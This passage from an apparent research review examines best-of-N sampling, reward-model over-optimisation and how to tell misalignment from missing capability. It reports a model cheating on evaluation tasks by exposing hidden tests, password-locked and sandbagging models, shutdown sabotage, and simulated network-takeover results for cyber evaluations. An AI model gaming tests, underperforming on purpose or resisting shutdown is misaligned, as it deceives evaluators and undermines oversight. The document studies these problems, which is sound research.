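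In mathematics, a false positive is a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that the results differed at every N. On AIME problems, general-purpose models had more false positives than models specialised in mathematics.

### Reward models and over-optimisation

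A reward model gives graded scores, so a larger search can keep finding answers that score higher. Stiennon and Cobbe's teams had both seen true quality eventually fall, but measuring the decline precisely would have taken a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of the human raters.

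The researchers defined true quality as the score from a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then used a proxy to pick the best of N replies from a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, and scored the chosen reply with the gold-standard model.

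The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over an ordinary sample, and $d$ is the square root of the divergence, computed from N with the formula that Beirami and colleagues later proved to be an upper bound. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation offsets this. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the divergence is four times as large. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the gain can decline very slowly as N increases. If it peaked at 100 samples, it would not return to zero until about 5 million.

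Gao and colleagues proposed this curve from data with up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the curve than a good fit to existing data.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better replies than the smaller generator and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The location of the peak therefore seems to depend mainly on the proxy, although the researchers compared only two generators.

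Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but expected quality still rises with the score. If quality and noise vary equally, expected quality rises half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer replies were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep giving longer replies higher scores even after the extra length stopped helping.

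Quality often rises and then falls as selection gets stronger, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so stronger selection never lowers expected quality. The paper also describes conditions under which quality falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

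*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the gold-standard design with newer models, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It found that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Performance stops improving once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, so stronger selection helps only if the reward model has enough data. Raising that limit is expensive. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit by only about 41 per cent.

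In both studies, a model stands in for the people whose preferences the reward model should predict. Gao and colleagues note that this omits a second source of error, since people may choose replies that only appear to be what they want.

### Selecting for reasoning that looks good

In *Best of n with misaligned reward models for Math reasoning*, Roger found a similar rise and fall when the gold standard was the right answer to a mathematics problem. Zephyr 1.6B, a small model weak at mathematics, wrote solutions to problems from MATH. Roger trained a classifier to distinguish solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones, then used it to choose the best of n solutions to other problems. As n grew, the share of chosen solutions with the right answer often rose and then fell.

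With enough samples, the model produced wrong solutions that the classifier rated above the right ones. The classifier had learned from about 15,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same kind of problem, so neither missing labels nor an unfamiliar subject explains this result.

In a second experiment, Roger tested what a deliberately bad selector could do without an obvious fall in the weak classifier's score. A stronger classifier, built on the mathematics model Deepseek-Math-7B-RL, also scored each solution, and the selector chose the solution with the highest value of

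$$(1-\epsilon)R_{\text{weak}}-\epsilon R_{\text{strong}}$$

The selector ranks solutions mostly by the weak classifier's score, but it also ranks them higher if the strong classifier rates them as bad. Suppose that a right solution scores 0.90 with the weak classifier and 0.95 with the strong one, while a wrong solution scores 0.89 and 0.05. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the right solution gets 0.863 and the wrong one 0.871, so the selector chooses the wrong one, even though its weak classifier score is only 0.01 lower than the right one's.

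In Roger's results, a very small $\epsilon$ sharply reduced accuracy while the weak score barely changed. The setup is artificial, and Roger questions why anyone would use such an untrusted reward model. But it shows that the selected answers can get almost the same score from a weak judge as before and contain many more errors.

### Is best-of-N the best way to select?

If strong selection exploits errors in a reward model, another way of using the same scores might work better than picking the highest-scoring sample. Two theoretical papers, which share an author, reach different conclusions about this because they measure success differently.

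*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures success by the average true reward of the returned answer. It assumes that the reward model has a small average squared error on the generator's ordinary samples. The reward model can still make large errors on rare answers, and best-of-N can return such an answer up to N times as often as the generator produces it. For example, a reward model might rate one in a thousand samples far too highly and the rest accurately. A single sample will almost always be rated accurately, but with a thousand samples there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is overrated, and the selector will probably choose it.

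They prove an upper bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison model. Leaving out logarithms and constants, it is

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error and $C$ measures how much more likely the comparison model's answers are under that model than under the generator. The first term shrinks as good answers become more likely to appear. The second grows as the search finds more answers that the reward model overrates. In the worst case, even the best choice of N leaves a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible method achieves one proportional to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, again leaving out constants.

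Their alternative sets a threshold score and returns a sample with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. An answer with an extremely high score is still more likely to be returned, but no longer automatically. They prove that the method achieves the better rate and that its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure success by win rate. They measure the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two ordinary samples is better. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so they argue that a measure of error should depend only on order. A proxy that adds a constant to every true reward has squared error but no error in this sense.

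Under these assumptions, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the earlier paper's alternative can be much worse. This is because win rate measures how often an answer is better, not by how much. Suppose the chosen answer is 1 point better than an ordinary one 90 per cent of the time and 20 points worse otherwise. Its win rate is 90 per cent, but on average it is 1.1 points worse. The proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare answers with very high true rewards, which affect the average a lot but the win rate very little.

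Sriraman and Block say that the two results do not formally contradict each other, and they agree that best-of-N can exploit errors in the reward when N is too large. They propose returning a random answer from the highest-scoring $1/M$ of the samples. With $M = 100$ and 10,000 samples, this means choosing at random from the top 100, so drawing more samples does not make the selection more extreme.

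The dispute has little effect on the mathematics and programming tests described earlier. When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate rank methods the same way, and both papers find best-of-N close to optimal if N is well chosen. For essays, summaries and stories, how to settle the dispute depends on whether a very bad reply should count more than a slightly bad one.

The two methods also differ less in experiments than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with their own method, using a small generator, Phi-3-Mini, and 8,192 samples per question. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N made the generator 5.6 per cent less accurate on GSM8K, while their method made it 0.9 per cent more accurate. With the two largest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12 to 13 per cent. The comparison favours their method, because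 they tuned it but used a fixed, very large N for best-of-N.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each answer's score, so an unfamiliar answer needs a higher score to be chosen. On GSM8K, accuracy with this method kept improving as N grew, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell.

### When the model finds the loophole

In the cases discussed so far, sampling turns up the selector's mistakes by chance. Gao and colleagues noted that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Current models sometimes exploit a scoring program within a single attempt.

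METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

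METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

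| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving tasks it only appeared to solve. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

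### How to detect a misleading gain

The simplest protection is to check the selected answers with a judge that was not used to select them. Stroebl and colleagues could measure false positives only because they had the extended tests. If they had used the original tests both to select programs and to score them, every selected program would have counted as correct.

A second judge can greatly change the result, even when the first is a respected benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether software maintainers would accept AI agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and found that they would have rejected about half. METR points out that this does not show the agents were unable to write acceptable patches, because, unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

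The second judge must make different mistakes from the first. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a second test accepts wrong programs at the same rate as the first, but independently. If the selector requires both tests to pass, the limit on accuracy rises from 17 to 80 per cent. If both tests miss the same bugs, the limit stays at 17 per cent. Once the second test helps select programs, it can no longer serve as an independent check, so the researcher needs a third.

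*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that combining the top five or ten imperfect verifiers consistently worked better than using the single best one on the difficult question sets GPQA and MMLU Pro.

It also helps to report both the selecting score and the independent judge's score for a range of N. In the table of false passes, the pass rate rises from 46 to 100 per cent between 10 and 1,000 samples, while true accuracy stays below 17 per cent. A result at a single N would not show whether accuracy was still rising, had levelled off or had begun to fall. Researchers who want to report the best N should choose it using a separate set of questions.

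A third check is to keep the samples the same and change the selector. The table shows how much this mattered in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It gives the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy when each reward model selects from 8,192 samples. The MMLU questions are on mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
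| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The other rows show that Phi-3-Mini's samples contained better answers to GSM8K questions than its average one, but a researcher who had only OASST might conclude that they did not. Size alone does not determine which selector works best, since Llama-RM gained more than the larger ArmoRM on MATH.

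To find out whether the generator itself can recognise its better answers, researchers also need to compare its judgement with that of other models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) has each model verify its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. It records the verifiers' overall accuracy and how often they accept wrong solutions.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) suggests that a model may be bad at detecting its own repeated mistakes. It used probes on other models' internal states to detect errors by Qwen2.5-7B. These probes all did better than a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own states, even though two of the other models had only 3 billion parameters. Among models of the same size, those from a different series did better, so another model is a useful safeguard against shared errors.

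## Whether the gap shows misalignment or missing capability

Suppose the selector is sound and a model's selected answers are better than its default ones. The model may be misaligned, meaning that it could do what the user wants but does something else. Or it may lack an ability it needs to give the better answer on the first attempt. A misaligned model needs different training, whereas a model that lacks the ability needs more knowledge or computation.

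### The Codex definition

Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. If it fails only because it can't output A, they call it incompetent. The conditions for misalignment are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them could still be misaligned in some other sense.

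The definition of misalignment does not require the model to have a motive. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent such models have intentions, and they put "chooses" in quotation marks. They think Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the text in its prompt than to help the user.

A model counts as capable of a task X even if the ability is latent, and there are two ways to show that it has the ability. The first is to get the model to do X by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than was used in pre-training, altering its internals, or using any other technique that brings out abilities without adding them. The second is to find another task Y that the model can do, but could not do without also doing X.

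It can be hard to say when a technique adds an ability. Training on a hundred thousand worked solutions could well teach a model something new, even though they would be a tiny share of its pre-training data. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition based only on prompts. A model has a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. The same test can apply to a selector. An answer key that picks between "yes" and "no" is like the dictionary, because it supplies the whole answer.

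### The experiment with buggy prompts

Chen and colleagues tested their definition by changing the prompt rather than by selecting among samples. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each, such as an off-by-one error or a single-character typo. Most of these programs would run without an error message but give a wrong answer. The researchers then asked Codex to solve 158 problems using three versions of the prompt. One began with three other problems and their correct solutions, another began with three problems and buggy solutions, and the third had no examples. Some prompts also told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

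Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The added instruction helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

The model's performance after correct examples supports the first condition. Three solved problems could hardly teach a model to program, so they must mostly have brought out an ability it already had. The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model would be easy to fine-tune to detect the instruction to write correct code, and inferred that it could tell when the user wanted such code. They did not test this assumption, though it is plausible because the instruction is a fixed line of text.

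Buggy prompts might also be so unlike Codex's training data that it can't write good code after them, in which case the first condition would fail. Chen and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains many bugs of the kind they used.

The gap's growth with model size has two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at matching the quality of the preceding code, as one would expect from training to predict the next token. But the gap in percentage points could also grow because larger models start from higher success rates. If buggy examples halved every model's success rate, a model that normally solved 10 per cent of problems would lose 5 points, while one that solved 40 per cent would lose 20.

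The experiment has one clear advantage over best-of-N as a test for misalignment, which is that the better answers can't be due to extra attempts. It compares single answers from the same model, written with about the same amount of computation and without a selector.

### Which condition does best-of-N support?

Most best-of-N results support only the first of Chen and colleagues' two conditions, and how strongly they do so depends on the selector.

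| Evidence | Could the model output the better answer? | Can the model tell which answer is better? | Does the model know which answer the user wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with an answer key or tests | Yes, within N attempts, unless it guessed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gain with a separate reward model | Yes, within N attempts, unless it guessed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gain with the model's own score | Yes, within N attempts, unless it guessed | Yes, at least in part | Only if the score responds to the request |

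The middle question is easily confused with the second condition, but it is separate from both conditions. A model may be able to tell a working program from a broken one without knowing which the user wants. Usually the user wants the working program, but a teacher preparing a debugging exercise wants the broken one.

To test the second condition, researchers could keep the two outputs fixed and change the request. Let $x_A$ be a request for which the user wants A, $x_B$ a request for which the user wants B, and $s$ the model's own score for how well an output meets a request. The model can tell the two situations apart if

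$$s(x_A, A) > s(x_A, B) \quad \text{and} \quad s(x_B, B) > s(x_B, A)$$

A score that is always higher for working code satisfies the first inequality but fails the second. Ordinary best-of-N tests check only the first, because every question asks for a right answer.

### The case for calling the gap misalignment

For most of the benchmarks described so far, there is little doubt about what the user wants. Someone who asks for the price of 16 glasses wants the right price, and a model that can follow the question has enough information to tell that. If the model can also write the right answer, and its own score ranks that answer first, it meets both of Chen and colleagues' conditions for misalignment whenever it gives a wrong answer instead.

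Wang and Zhou's results with PaLM-2 come close to this case. The model wrote all the paths, and its own probabilities often picked out a right answer that greedy decoding had missed.

The definition of misalignment compares a model's output with what the user wants, not with what training rewarded. PaLM-2 can therefore count as misaligned when it gives a wrong but likely continuation, even though it was trained to continue text. People raised the same objection about Codex, since a model that imitates code should follow buggy code with more buggy code. But if we judged misalignment by the training objective, no model that did well on its objective could count as misaligned, even if the objective was a bad one.

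Blaming the decoder doesn't help much either, because the decoding method is part of the system the user receives and its designers can change it. It does change what is at fault, though. If a different decoding method would give the right answer from the same probabilities, the model's weights may need no correction.

On this view, the gain from choosing among samples with the model's own score directly measures how much better the system could serve its users with what the model already contains. Training often recovers much of this gain in single answers, and one side in the dispute over reinforcement learning takes this as a sign that the model already had the ability.

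### A cooperative model with the same gap

The main argument against this view is that checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. A fully cooperative model with limited computation would then show the same gap.

Suppose a user asks a model for a prime factor of 8,051, which is 83 × 97. The model can check a proposed factor with one division, but to find the smaller factor by trial, it may have to divide by most of the 24 primes below 90. If the model has only enough computation to guess one of those primes at random for each answer, it will be right about 4 per cent of the time. If it draws 100 guesses and checks each with a division, it will find 83 in 98.6 per cent of cases.

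That is a gain of more than 94 points, with all the selection done by the model's own check. The model can also identify what the user wants. But it did its best every time, and changing its willingness to help would not improve its single guesses.

The difference can be much larger for 3-SAT, the logic problem Saunders and colleagues used in their tests. Checking whether a set of true/false values satisfies a formula with 80 clauses takes at most 80 short steps, but if the formula has 20 variables, there are more than a million possible sets of values. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but no known method is fast for every formula.

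The argument works because "capable of outputting A" doesn't specify how much computation the model may use. Best-of-N with 100 samples uses at least 100 times as much computation for generation as a single answer, plus the computation for scoring. It shows that the model can find A with that much computation. Showing misalignment requires the stronger result that the model could have given A with the computation it had when it gave B.

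The factoring example also shows how to tell the two explanations apart. If the model can reason at length before answering, it can try all 24 primes and give the right factor in a single answer, so limited computation no longer explains a wrong one. A few demonstrations of correct answers would not enable a model to factor large numbers without intermediate steps. If such demonstrations greatly improve a model's single answers to new questions, the obstacle was probably not a lack of computation.

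Even a model that can't find the factor could say so instead of stating a wrong one. One more division would show that its guess is wrong, and most users would rather read "I did not find a factor" than "61". If the model has enough computation left for that check, it may still meet the conditions for misalignment, with A as the admission of failure instead of the right answer. A best-of-N test that scores only right answers would miss this, because it scores both replies zero.

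The argument is much weaker for questions that need little search. Recalling that Volvo Buses makes the B58 requires the model to supply more information than recognising the name does, but it involves no search comparable to factoring a number. The argument doesn't apply to the buggy-prompt experiment, where both kinds of prompt allowed the model about the same amount of computation.

### Two objections to the definition

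Critics have also questioned the definition itself, partly because users want several things at once. They prefer working code to buggy code if all else is equal, but they also want code that is short, clear and easy to change. A buggy program may be better in those other ways. To call the model misaligned, one would have to show that it could have written a program that was better overall, and that it understood how the user would weigh these qualities.

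A defender of the definition can accept this and add "all else being equal". In principle, A would stand for the best answer by the user's standards and B for every worse one, but narrower categories such as working and buggy code are easier to study. The added phrase probably makes no difference in the buggy-prompt experiment, since an off-by-one error does not make a program clearer or shorter.

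The objection matters more for best-of-N, because selection can improve one quality at the expense of others. Selecting by unit tests favours programs that pass, including many that the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected. A higher test score therefore doesn't prove that the user would have preferred the selected program.

Defenders also concede that single examples are weak evidence for the second condition. A classifier that guessed at random would sometimes identify what the user wanted, and a researcher could pick those cases and claim that the model understood. Supporting that claim requires a large set of requests on which the model does clearly better than chance.

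The other objection is to the second way of showing that a model has a capability X, which is to find a task Y that requires X. One can rarely know that Y requires X without looking inside the model, because the model may solve Y by another route whose result happens to imply the answer to X.

Suppose that a model picks 3,901 over 3,900 as the product of 47 and 83. It can do this without multiplying them, because 7 times 3 is 21, so the product must end in 1, which rules out 3,900. To write the answer unaided, it would need to do the full multiplication. A gain from own-score selection therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the model could work out the answer directly.

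The critics add that if the model can do X separately, a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning should bring it out, so the second way is unnecessary. Defenders reply that this may not always work. A model might use a piece of knowledge when it makes plans but have no connection from that knowledge to what it writes, as people may act on knowledge they can't put into words. Defenders accept that identifying such cases requires assumptions about the model's internal workings. The experiments with probes described earlier are one attempt to find them, but they often left it unclear whether the model used the information the probe found.

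### Abilities that researchers planted

With an ordinary model, no one knows in advance which abilities are latent. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a known hidden ability. These "password-locked" models perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover, so the researchers could measure how much of it each technique recovered without the password.

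The main tests used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. In most of these tests the weak model had 1 billion parameters.

| What the researchers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good demonstrations, programming and mathematics | Most of the hidden ability, often from a single demonstration |
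| Good demonstrations, exam questions | Most of it, from a few hundred demonstrations |
| Good demonstrations, explaining faults in code | A large part, but clearly less than the password did |
| Demonstrations by a weaker 7-billion-parameter model | More than that model's own level, but often far less than the password did |
| No demonstrations, only marks for right and wrong answers | Most of it on programming and explaining faults, if the starting answers were good enough |

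One solved problem can't teach a model to solve thousands of others, so fine-tuning on one demonstration must have revealed an ability the model already had. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's answers also raised accuracy slightly. Those answers could not have taught the model to outperform the weak model, so training itself seems to have weakened the lock.

Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and the effect carried over between programming and mathematics. On exam questions, the transfer depended more on the subject. Researchers may therefore be able to test for an ability without demonstrations of every form it can take.

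Reinforcement learning was less reliable because it needs correct answers to reward. When the model imitated the weakest model on mathematics, it produced few correct solutions to reward, and the results were worse. When the researchers made the model imitate random text, training recovered almost nothing.

Prompting alone was sometimes not enough to get good answers. The model still answered the exam questions weakly when given one solved example. But Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts, and they warn against using them to judge how well such prompts work.

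These scores don't show how well best-of-N would have recovered the hidden abilities, because the researchers measured performance by the model's greedy answer to each problem. Some of their training methods did select among sampled answers, but only to create training data. In expert iteration, for example, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers and repeated the process. Best-of-N would instead have selected among several answers to the same problem.

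In best-of-N sampling, a locked model that imitates a weak model well should be right about as often as the weak model and have similar coverage. A researcher who saw only the samples couldn't tell a strong model with a hidden ability from a model that never had it. High coverage wouldn't distinguish them either, because even a very weak model can reach it on competition mathematics with enough attempts. Fine-tuning both models on the same few demonstrations would be more informative, because only the locked one should improve sharply.

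This is a prediction, and the imitation is never perfect. In several cases, training on the locked model's own answers recovered much of its ability, so those answers included at least some good ones. Selecting by the model's own score might work better or worse than selecting with a key, depending on whether the lock also affects how the model judges answers.

Planted abilities also differ from natural ones. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and the researchers had trained it to perform well on the same task they later tried to unlock. An ability that a model has never practised may be harder to bring out. In a much smaller experiment, models locked throughout their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked only at the end, but they did unlock.

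These tests mainly address the first of the two conditions for misalignment. A locked model is certainly capable of the better answer, and it can tell whether the password is present. But it was trained to answer badly when the password is absent. The tests did not measure whether it can tell that an ordinary user wants a good answer.

Later work has extended these comparisons to models given an incentive and an instruction to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations as a strong way to recover hidden ability. Its own method intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. It searches for heads where an intervention reveals the hidden ability but barely changes accuracy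 when the model is answering honestly. Measuring accuracy on honest answers is a useful control, because an intervention that improved those too might be adding ability instead of uncovering it.

### How much evidence does a claim of misalignment need?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of human-like failures in AI, such as deception and sandbagging, claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of claim. A behavioural claim states how often a model does something in a given setting, as measured by a given evaluator. A functional claim states that the behaviour reliably has an effect that matters for safety, such as misleading users. A causal claim states why the behaviour occurs, and researchers must support it by intervening on the supposed cause and testing other explanations.

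A gain from best-of-N is behavioural evidence. It shows how much a model improved on its default answers with a particular sampling method and selector. The gain alone does not support the causal claim that the model "knows the answer but withholds it".

In the buggy-prompt experiment, the researchers changed the examples and kept the problems the same, so the results support a stronger claim, that buggy examples cause Codex to write worse code than correct ones do. The experiment does not show how this happens inside the model, but the definition of misalignment that Chen and colleagues used doesn't require that.

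Gupta and colleagues describe a case where another explanation mattered. One study reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, even when told to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour was real, but a later investigation traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and to incentives to finish the task.

The simplest rival explanations for a gap between default and selected answers are that the request was unclear and that the model lacked the computation to find the answer. Each predicts different effects from small changes to the test. The table lists the changes that should greatly improve the default answer if the explanation in the first column is the only cause of the gap.

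| Explanation | State the request more clearly | Allow more reasoning | Fine-tune on a few good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request was unclear | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| One answer allows too little computation | No | Yes | No |
| The model has the ability but does not use it | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Usually |

Real gaps can have several causes at once, so these tests would more often show how much each cause contributes than identify a single cause. The last row is less certain than the others. Greenblatt and colleagues' results support it for planted abilities, but no one can check it directly for natural ones.

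The evaluator can change the result too. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers from fine-tuned models with different AI judges and slightly different cut-off rules, and the share of answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also found that two existing deception probes often flagged harmless text, such as sarcasm and lines recited by an actor, as deceptive. A probe used as the selector in best-of-N could similarly respond to style.

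Some researchers object that high standards of proof can delay action on serious risks, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring, further study and outside evaluation. They ask only that people who act on uncertain evidence describe it as uncertain. This seems right for best-of-N sampling. A developer who finds that a model writes a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts has reason to act, even without knowing why the other ninety-nine attempts didn't produce one.

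### Repeated attempts in safety evaluations

Tests of dangerous abilities often count how many of several attempts succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute used this approach in April 2026 to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on multi-step simulated attacks.

One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from the first survey of a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

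A success rate of 30 per cent is poor for someone who wants a dependable tool but high for someone assessing risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, the model would succeed three times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, but ten attempts would include at least one success 97 per cent of the time.

An attacker can also recognise success without the model's help, because an attempt either gives control of the network or doesn't. The outcome serves as a ground-truth checker, so coverage is the right measure here.

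But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even at the lower end, ten further attempts would have an even chance of including a success. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, since two equally capable versions with a success rate of 45 per cent would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

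The simulated networks were small, and the model started with access to them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that they had no active defenders or security monitoring. Defenders would make each attempt harder, and a failed attempt could also prevent the next one. Suppose that 30 per cent of attempts succeed and that half of the failures alert a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding would be at most 46 per cent, however many attempts the attacker planned. An attacker with many targets would be less constrained, since being shut out of one network would not stop attempts on another.

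The distinction between misalignment and missing capability matters most when every attempt fails. The evaluator can then put an upper limit on the model's success rate, but only for the model as tested. If the model has an ability it doesn't use in the test, an attacker who can fine-tune it on a few good examples may get a much higher rate. Drawing more samples from the same prompt would lower the limit without reducing that risk, so the evaluator also needs to try fine-tuning the model before concluding that it lacks the ability.
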